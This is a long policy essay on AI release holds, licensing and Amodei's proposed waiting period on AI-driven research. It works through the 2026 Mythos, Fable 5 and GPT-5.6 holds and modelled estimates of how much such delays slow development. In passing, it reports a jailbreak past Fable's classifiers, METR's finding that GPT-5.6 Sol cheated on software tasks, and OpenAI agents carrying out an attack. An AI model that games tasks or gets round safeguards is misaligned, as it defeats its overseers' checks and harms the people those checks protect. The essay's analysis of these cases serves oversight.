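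A small water utility may not need the model itself, though, if somebody else uses it to scan the utility's software and sends the patch. The June order provides for a clearinghouse that is supposed to do roughly this. Hayes and colleagues explain that it would coordinate AI-assisted scanning, check the findings and manage patch distribution in sectors such as healthcare, banking and utilities. If the clearinghouse works, it will answer most of the objection that a hold shuts out defenders. Otherwise, small defenders will lose from a hold even when they know exactly how long it will last.

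### Faults that appear only in use

OpenAI maintains that gradual release makes AI safer. In 2019 it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. At the time, it expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated weak systems with great caution as practice. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which people learn from each one how to handle the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this approach "iterative deployment" and says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The developer learns from release how people misuse the model, and society gets time to adjust while the models are still fairly weak.

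The newest wording, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), is more guarded. According to the paper, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers must test models before release, monitor them closely, and be able to pause them or roll them back.

Public use can quickly reveal rare faults that even a much longer review would probably miss. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. Examiners who hold 10,000 conversations with the model have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and tripling the length of the review would raise that chance to only about 3%. If the public then holds 10 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day.

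Lyons, following his colleague Bronwyn Howell, also argues that the comparison with drugs fails. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are bounded and researchers can measure them. A language model receives an almost endless variety of requests, and its developers can't predict all its errors. He concludes that a safety certificate would give at most "a false sense of security". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, uses the same phrase in a news article republished by Encode, an AI advocacy group. Official approval might even make people less watchful after a model's release.

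These are good reasons not to rely on laboratory tests alone, but they don't show that the whole public has to be the test group. In the example above, 50,000 trial users each holding ten conversations a day would run into the fault about once every two days. OpenAI discovered the unwanted behaviour that led to its 2026 statement without a public release. The behaviour escaped the usual tests but appeared during limited, monitored use inside the company, which then paused access and built new tests and safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledges that it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

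Developers can learn from releasing a model only if the first failure is survivable and they can withdraw the model. They can't withdraw it once the weights are public, as an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also notes. It is therefore better to offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, if at all.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has a different complaint, about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reports his view that the doctrine favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If dangers become visible only in use, a developer will seldom have that evidence beforehand, so the doctrine would allow almost every release.

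The argument from use therefore counts against any hold during which nobody outside the laboratory uses the model, even if the hold has a fixed end date. It is compatible with widening access slowly.

### Arbitrary power and capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry or its largest companies bend regulation to their own advantage. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". In March 2026 Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted developers to ask Washington for permission to release models, which he found "excessively heavy-handed" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). In August he warned of "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. The same fear helps explain his part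 in stopping the May order. According to Lawfare, he reportedly told Trump of concerns that a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

A licence can protect leading companies without anyone intending it. Developers pay for a review before they earn anything from the model, which is easier for a rich company than a new one. Lyons adds that licensing pushes companies to make similar products, so they have fewer ways to compete.

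Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training cost. Kahn agrees and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. A newcomer also loses its exemption and needs a licence once it reaches the frontier, which is when it most threatens the leading companies.

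Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to requiring permission at all. He advocates "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when people can build things without prior approval. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. He argues that America has generally regulated computing after harm occurs, and he and Chilson opposed an "FDA for algorithms" as early as June 2023, in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. He has also warned that enforcement would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to R Street's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. That warning applies mainly to licences for training, because secret training is much harder for officials to detect than a public release.

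Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of approval. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to test carefully, and no official has to decide when it has tested enough. This works well for harms that a court can trace to one product and that the company can afford to pay for, but badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and compensation doesn't undo an epidemic. The case for checking first is much stronger for those harms. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, argues for checking first because the country already regulates other products that could endanger health and safety.

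Many critics object more to not knowing the rules than to the wait. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "a step in the right direction", though he feared that officials could use their discretion against companies they disliked. Ten days later the government imposed export controls on Fable 5. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (July 2026), Londoño argued that the improvised process was worse than a formal one modelled on the FDA. He dislikes formal approval too, but it would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The worry extends beyond the right. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De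 Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

An unexpected delay also costs the developer money. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's point that developers recover much of a model's high training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. In a hypothetical example, a model earns most of its profit in its first 26 weeks. If officials unexpectedly hold it for four weeks while competitors carry on, the developer loses about 15% of that time. If every developer must wait four weeks, competing models are delayed too, and the developer keeps its 26 weeks. It still has to finance the model for an extra month, but it can plan for that cost.

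Congress could remove much of this objection by limiting what officials may decide. Londoño wants a statute with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks, and with checks on the regulators. It could also set a deadline and require written reasons for a refusal. Courts would impose limits too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers how the First Amendment and administrative law would constrain a licensing regime, and suggests that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. None of this would satisfy Thierer, who rejects prior approval however fair it is. But Londoño and Ball object mainly to unpredictability, which a published standard with a firm deadline would mostly fix.

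### Rivals that do not wait

The last argument is about competition between countries. If American developers must wait for a license and Chinese developers don't, the delay shortens America's lead without making the world safer, because Chinese developers will build the same dangerous capability a little later, without a review. Sacks argues that a licensing agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", and he expects China to reject the same constraints. Thierer also doubts that China would follow American rules. Trump gave the same reason when he postponed the May order.

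The effect of a review on the lead depends on what the review stops. Suppose America is six months ahead and each review takes one month. If a developer can use the model internally during the review, its next model is ready on time, and the lead in released products falls to five months and stays there. If work on the next model can't start until the review ends, each review takes another month off the lead, which is gone after six models. A critic who objects to a release licence on these grounds has to explain why the second case applies.

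Supporters of delay reply that a lead is useful partly because the leader can pause and use some of it to work on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that it is unclear who is currently ahead and that any lead is only a few months, which leaves little time for a pause.

Governments could also try to agree with their rivals on a shared delay, or exempt models built for national security. Kahn mentions such an exemption but thinks it is probably a bad idea. Bostrom warns that it could push AI work into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Fixing and publishing the waiting time in advance doesn't help, because a rival still gains the same month. If this argument is right, it counts against every delay that the rival doesn't share.

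## What three held-back releases in 2026 showed

Both sides make claims about how people would use the time while a finished model stays off the market. Three releases held back between April and July 2026 offer some evidence. All three models were unusually good at hacking, so these cases are a weak guide to delays over other dangers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations and withholding it from everyone else. It made that decision itself, so that the makers of important software could fix security flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

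The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, counts more than 10,000 serious flaws (high or critical severity). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla could move fast because it controls its own code and employs people to fix it.

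Open-source software was much harder to repair. It underlies much of the internet, but many of its maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic sent them most of its reports without having an outside security firm check the flaws first, so some may be false alarms. The maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

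*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public count of flaws in open-source projects on May 22. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count through November 2, including flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
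| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about three a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true pace is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers don't announce. But nearly 33,000 more possible flaws hadn't reached the maintainers, largely because people can check only so many at a time. No plausible hold would last until volunteers had repaired everything, and a longer hold would achieve little unless they got more help.

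Outsiders doubt some of Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details behind its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found some evidence to the contrary, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

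About five months into the project, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its more detailed ledger of individual flaws. The dashboard gave a total of 421 patches, but the ledger listed only 202. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude overrated the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. If the partners relied on similar ratings, the headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws is too high. The repairs are still real, though, and Mozilla's alone would have justified some delay.

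The 63-day hold gave some defenders a head start, but the work on safeguards, not whether enough software was safe, determined when the public got access. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated on June 2 that the necessary safeguards didn't exist yet. A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with new safeguards.

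### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which has the stronger safeguards, and a small number of trusted Glasswing partners got Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

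According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers including the American government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards before launch. On June 12, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

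Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to do some security work it should have refused. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific reasons and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and the possibility of Chinese access to Mythos had also alarmed the administration.

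Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same work. Anthropic argued that government recalls over findings this narrow would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent law with technical standards.

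Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but many security experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter that Stamos organized (Stamos et al., 2026, *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*). They pointed out that a model has to recognize insecure code to write secure code, and they asked for scientific tests, proper rule-making and time for companies to fix problems before the government acts.

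The letter also argues that the directive took the best models away from defenders, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are nearly as good, Fable gives little extra help to attackers or defenders, so removing it does defenders little harm. Anthropic's position is more consistent. The company considers Mythos 5 better at hacking than any other model, and maintains only that this jailbreak did not unlock those superior abilities.

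Other critics objected more broadly. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that there are too few people to check and patch flaws, and that an order against foreign access did not help the maintainers who needed the model. David Sacks warned that restricting the best American models departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But he had conceded on a podcast that there was "some truth" in the alarm about Mythos's hacking ability.

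During the hold, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often, though the company gives no figure for that. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, which makes sense because officials could approve a short list of users much more easily than the whole public.

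CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were also that strong, it is hard to see why the government had to withdraw Fable while Anthropic improved them. Officials may have had unpublished evidence, but on the public evidence, Anthropic could have made the repair with the model still online.

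The episode also led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. The company began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. Had the scale existed on June 12, officials could have set a deadline for repairs if the jailbreak scored low and reserved an immediate recall for a high score.

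### GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested it.

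OpenAI agreed, and from June 26 only about 20 approved customers could use the model. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. Sam Altman told staff more bluntly that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

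OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search for jailbreaks that would work across many requests. In tests on two browsers, Sol, the most capable version of GPT‑5.6, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI planned to use the preview partly to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

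CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Quartz reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The public release followed on July 9, after 13 days. Neither account identifies the concerns or what OpenAI changed, so readers cannot tell from them whether the extra tests found anything important.

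The government's request may not have caused all 13 days of the delay. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the full launch. If OpenAI would have done that testing before release anyway, the request added very little delay. If it would have released the model on June 26 and continued testing afterwards, the request caused the full 13 days. OpenAI's complaint suggests that it considered the model ready, but it didn't publish the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

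OpenAI cooperated but objected to the process. It said government control of access shouldn't become "the long-term default", because such control keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's use of existing powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

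The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, citing the voluntary June order. But about a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

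### Repairs, tests and improvisation

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 7 to June 9 | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |
| Days without public access | 63 | 19 | 13 |
| Trigger | Hacking ability | A reported jailbreak | Hacking ability close to Mythos |
| Who decided | Anthropic | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
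| Work done | Partners repaired software and Anthropic built safeguards | Anthropic retrained a classifier and CAISI checked it | CAISI and OpenAI ran more tests |
| Known change by the end | Fewer flaws in some software; new safeguards | The reported jailbreak almost always failed | None published |

The dates for Mythos Preview end when the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class. The Fable dates apply only to the public, since some American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26. Foreign partners waited longer. Quartz reported on July 9 that Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organizations.

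The Mythos Preview hold is good evidence that defenders can use a delay for repairs. It mainly helped organizations with their own code and paid staff, and it was far too short for most open-source maintainers. The head start may also have been shorter than Anthropic hoped. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On June 26, one of those companies, OpenAI, announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of hacking ability. Anthropic's partners had had Mythos Preview for 80 days by then.

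The government mostly wasted the time that Fable was offline. Anthropic did improve a safeguard, but the public evidence doesn't show that the danger justified a recall. The directive was also badly suited to the problem, because it was a rule about foreigners and a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. Anthropic couldn't apply the rule to individual users, so Americans lost access as well. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators complain that the two sides then settled the matter out of public view. They ask how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could appeal.

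GPT-5.6 is the best example of a delay used for testing, because government examiners and OpenAI's engineers worked together on a finished model and were done in two weeks. It is weak evidence that the testing was worth the wait, since nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows what they found. Officials also made up the procedure as they went, but that seems to have delayed OpenAI much less than it delayed Anthropic. OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the Fable directive and knew roughly what officials wanted.

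The hold was also about what customers might do with the model, which is only part of the danger. Checking customers' names does not prevent harm that comes from the model's own behavior. The evaluator METR found that Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, which the company disclosed less than two weeks after the release.

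A company can sometimes release a restricted version of a model instead of holding it back. Fable 5 came out with a very broad filter on biology questions, which Anthropic narrowed over the following weeks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by "weeks or months". Because of the earlier release, biologists had requests refused, but programmers and most other users didn't have to wait. This approach works only if the filter reliably stops dangerous requests and the danger comes from a subject that a filter can recognize.

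### Later holds

By autumn, companies were delaying models because of what the models might do on their own. OpenAI slowed the rollout of a new model in late September after tests revealed worrying autonomous behavior, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026). OpenAI said it needed stronger protections first.

On November 30, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said he was prepared to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Customers therefore know the purpose of this delay, its expected length and what could extend it, none of which they knew about Fable in June. But Anthropic itself judges whether its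 progress is satisfactory, and it has a financial reason to decide that it is.

### What nobody measured

Critics of the June holds warned of many harms, but nobody seems to have measured any. The five senators said customers might avoid American models and developers might delay their own releases. The security leaders warned of weaker defences. These predictions are reasonable, but none of the critics counted the projects that failed, the revenue lost or the hospital systems that went unrepaired because Fable was offline.

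The Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, gives a rough idea of what users lost. The Center for AI Safety reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects to a professional standard, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8, the next-best model. For every 100 such projects that customers attempted during the 19 days, they would have had about eight more successes with Fable than with Opus 4.8. The loss was real but modest. Customers still had Opus 4.8, and they'd had only three days to come to depend on Fable.

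The benefits are just as hard to measure. Nobody knows how many attacks the early repairs prevented, or whether anyone would have misused GPT-5.6 in late June. The absence of a disaster over such short periods proves very little. If leaving Fable online had carried a 2% chance of a serious attack each week, the chance of one during the 19 days would have been about 5%, so there would probably have been none even without the hold.

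To measure what a hold achieves, researchers would need a similar model released without one. The closest comparison in 2026, though imperfect, is Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Businesses used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Defenders can evidently make many repairs with public models, but attackers had access to Opus 4.7 too, and nobody counted what they did with it.

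Staged access could provide a better comparison. When Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, it could have chosen half of them by lottery to start a month earlier. Comparing the two groups' unrepaired flaws at the end of that month would have shown how much early access helps defenders. It wouldn't have shown how much the hold hindered attackers, because neither group would have included any.

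## Whether holding back a release slows development

Licensing may not slow AI progress, because a developer that can't sell a finished model can still use it to build the next one. If so, the people who support licensing because they expect it to slow progress are mistaken, as are those who oppose it for the same reason.

### Research during a hold

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for 63 days in the spring of 2026, but its own staff used the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use. Fudan University, summarizing a company document, reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing over 80% of the new code that Anthropic merged into its internal software, up from below 10% before early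 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the code came from Mythos Preview, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress. Still, Anthropic had finished Mythos 5, the next model of that class, by the day the hold ended.

A release hold also leaves the public further behind the developer. Even if every hold lasts equally long, the gap in capability grows when progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a 60-day hold keeps back as much progress as a 120-day hold used to. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months earlier. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on an index that combines many benchmarks, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The scores are approximate because the author read them off a graph.

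A wide gap between public models and a developer's internal ones is a problem for a policy meant to improve safety, because outside researchers would be studying much weaker models than the developer uses. A competitor that rents public models to write its own code would also fall behind.

### How a release hold can still slow research

A hold costs the developer revenue, and revenue pays for computing power. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If all this growth depended on new models and every model came out 30 days late, Anthropic's revenue on any given day would be about 17% lower than without the holds, and OpenAI's about 10% lower. Those figures are too high because customers would keep buying older models. A company can also cover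 a short gap with investors' money, but a year-long hold would be much harder to finance.

The developer also has to wait to learn from how the public uses the model. That feedback matters more for making the model useful to people in ordinary jobs than for making it better at AI research, where the developer's own staff can judge its work well.

Holding back releases may also weaken the incentive to hurry, depending on how the rule works. Under a fixed 60-day hold, a company that finishes ten days sooner can still sell its model ten days sooner, so it has almost as much reason to rush as before. If officials released models only on the first day of each quarter, a company that finished in January would gain nothing over one that finished in March. A queue would strengthen the incentive to hurry, since each developer would want to submit first.

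Finally, a hold may take people away from research. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic was pausing general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Those moves could slow the next model more than the lost sales do. But the slowdown would come from reassigning staff, which a company could do without holding back a release, or avoid during a hold by hiring other people.

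Holding back a release for a few weeks therefore probably slows research only slightly. It may free some computing power, because chips that would have served the new model's customers can run experiments instead. Supporters of delay who want slower research need a rule that applies to research itself, not just to releases.

### How much AI already speeds up research

That kind of rule matters more if AI is already speeding up its own development. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

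METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

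METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. If compute isn't the cause, cutting a developer's revenue for a few weeks is an especially weak way to slow development.

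The 80% figure also suggests roughly how much a restriction on internal use could slow development. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.2, or 40% lower than now. Removing AI entirely would cut the pace by somewhat more, because researchers were already getting some help from it before the increase.

These figures come mostly from tasks with clear right answers, and it is uncertain how well they apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check them properly. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

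### The waiting-period proposal

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei points out that some of it is routine, such as having a model write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved or able to understand the process. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

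To separate the two, his November essay proposes an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The restriction would cover only capabilities work, so researchers could still use the new model to study its safety or repair security flaws.

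Unlike a release hold, Amodei's rule would let customers have the model on the first day while the developer's capability researchers waited.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh reports that safety and security work is exempt. Amodei said the company may lengthen the period over time.

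The six-week delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 also concerns development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, though Johnson described the delay as one in releasing a finished model. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Separately, the company had temporarily limited its own staff's use of another frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

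### How much a wait would slow development

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 120 days and needs each generation to help build the next. If a 60-day licensing delay stops all work on the next model, the cycle lengthens from 120 days to 180, and the pace falls by a third.

That is the most a wait could slow development, because staff would keep doing research with the previous model. Suppose research goes 20% faster with the newest model than with the previous one. During a 60-day wait, staff would do work that takes 50 days with the newest model. The remaining work would then take 70 days, so the cycle would last 130 days instead of 120. The table gives the results for all three waits.

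| Wait | Cycle if research stops | Fall in pace | Cycle if the previous model helps | Fall in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 0% | 120 days | 0% |
| 14 days | 134 days | 10% | 122 days | 2% |
| 60 days | 180 days | 33% | 130 days | 8% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 43% | 135 days | 11% |

The 20% assumption is invented, and the result depends on it. If the newest model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 150 days and cut the pace by 20%. The more useful each new model is to researchers, the more a wait slows them down. But the 43% in the table looks implausibly high for now, because by METR's figures a company would lose about that much if it gave up nearly all of AI's help.

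A wait of fixed length also has more effect when generations come faster. If a company could build a new generation in 30 days, a 60-day wait that stopped all work would cut the pace by two thirds. If work continued with the previous model's help, the effect would again be smaller, but a 60-day-old model would be further behind than it is today. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because a waiting period has little effect while progress is slow and a larger one as it speeds up.

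Forecasters have tried to estimate the effect in more detail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

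| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Later milestones slip further because more generations of AI models have been held back by then. Lifland stresses that his numbers are the middle of a very wide range. The two sets of estimates are also based on the same model, so their agreement adds little confidence. Gould and Bostock attribute the small delays to researchers carrying on with a model that is only slightly behind, as in the invented example.

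Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's waiting period would gain far less than the extra year or two he hopes for. By their estimates, it is a useful restraint, but anyone who thinks safety research needs years would have to ask for much longer waits or additional limits. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would bar companies from using any AI in AI research until nine months after its training.

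Postponing pretraining seems to slow development even less. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run starts later but produces a better model. The postponement may still be worthwhile for the security repairs.

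### Whether one company should wait alone

Olle Häggström, who had already condemned the case for acceleration, was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from a model that it can no longer stop. Waiting 14 days at each generation would gain humanity 84 days, or less than three months. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He thinks the driver should stop, and after reading Amodei's new essay he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

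His figure of 84 days is generous to Anthropic, as he says, because he assumes no progress during the waits. If the previous model helped, as in the invented example, six waits would gain about 14 days in total.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it unless competitors do the same. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

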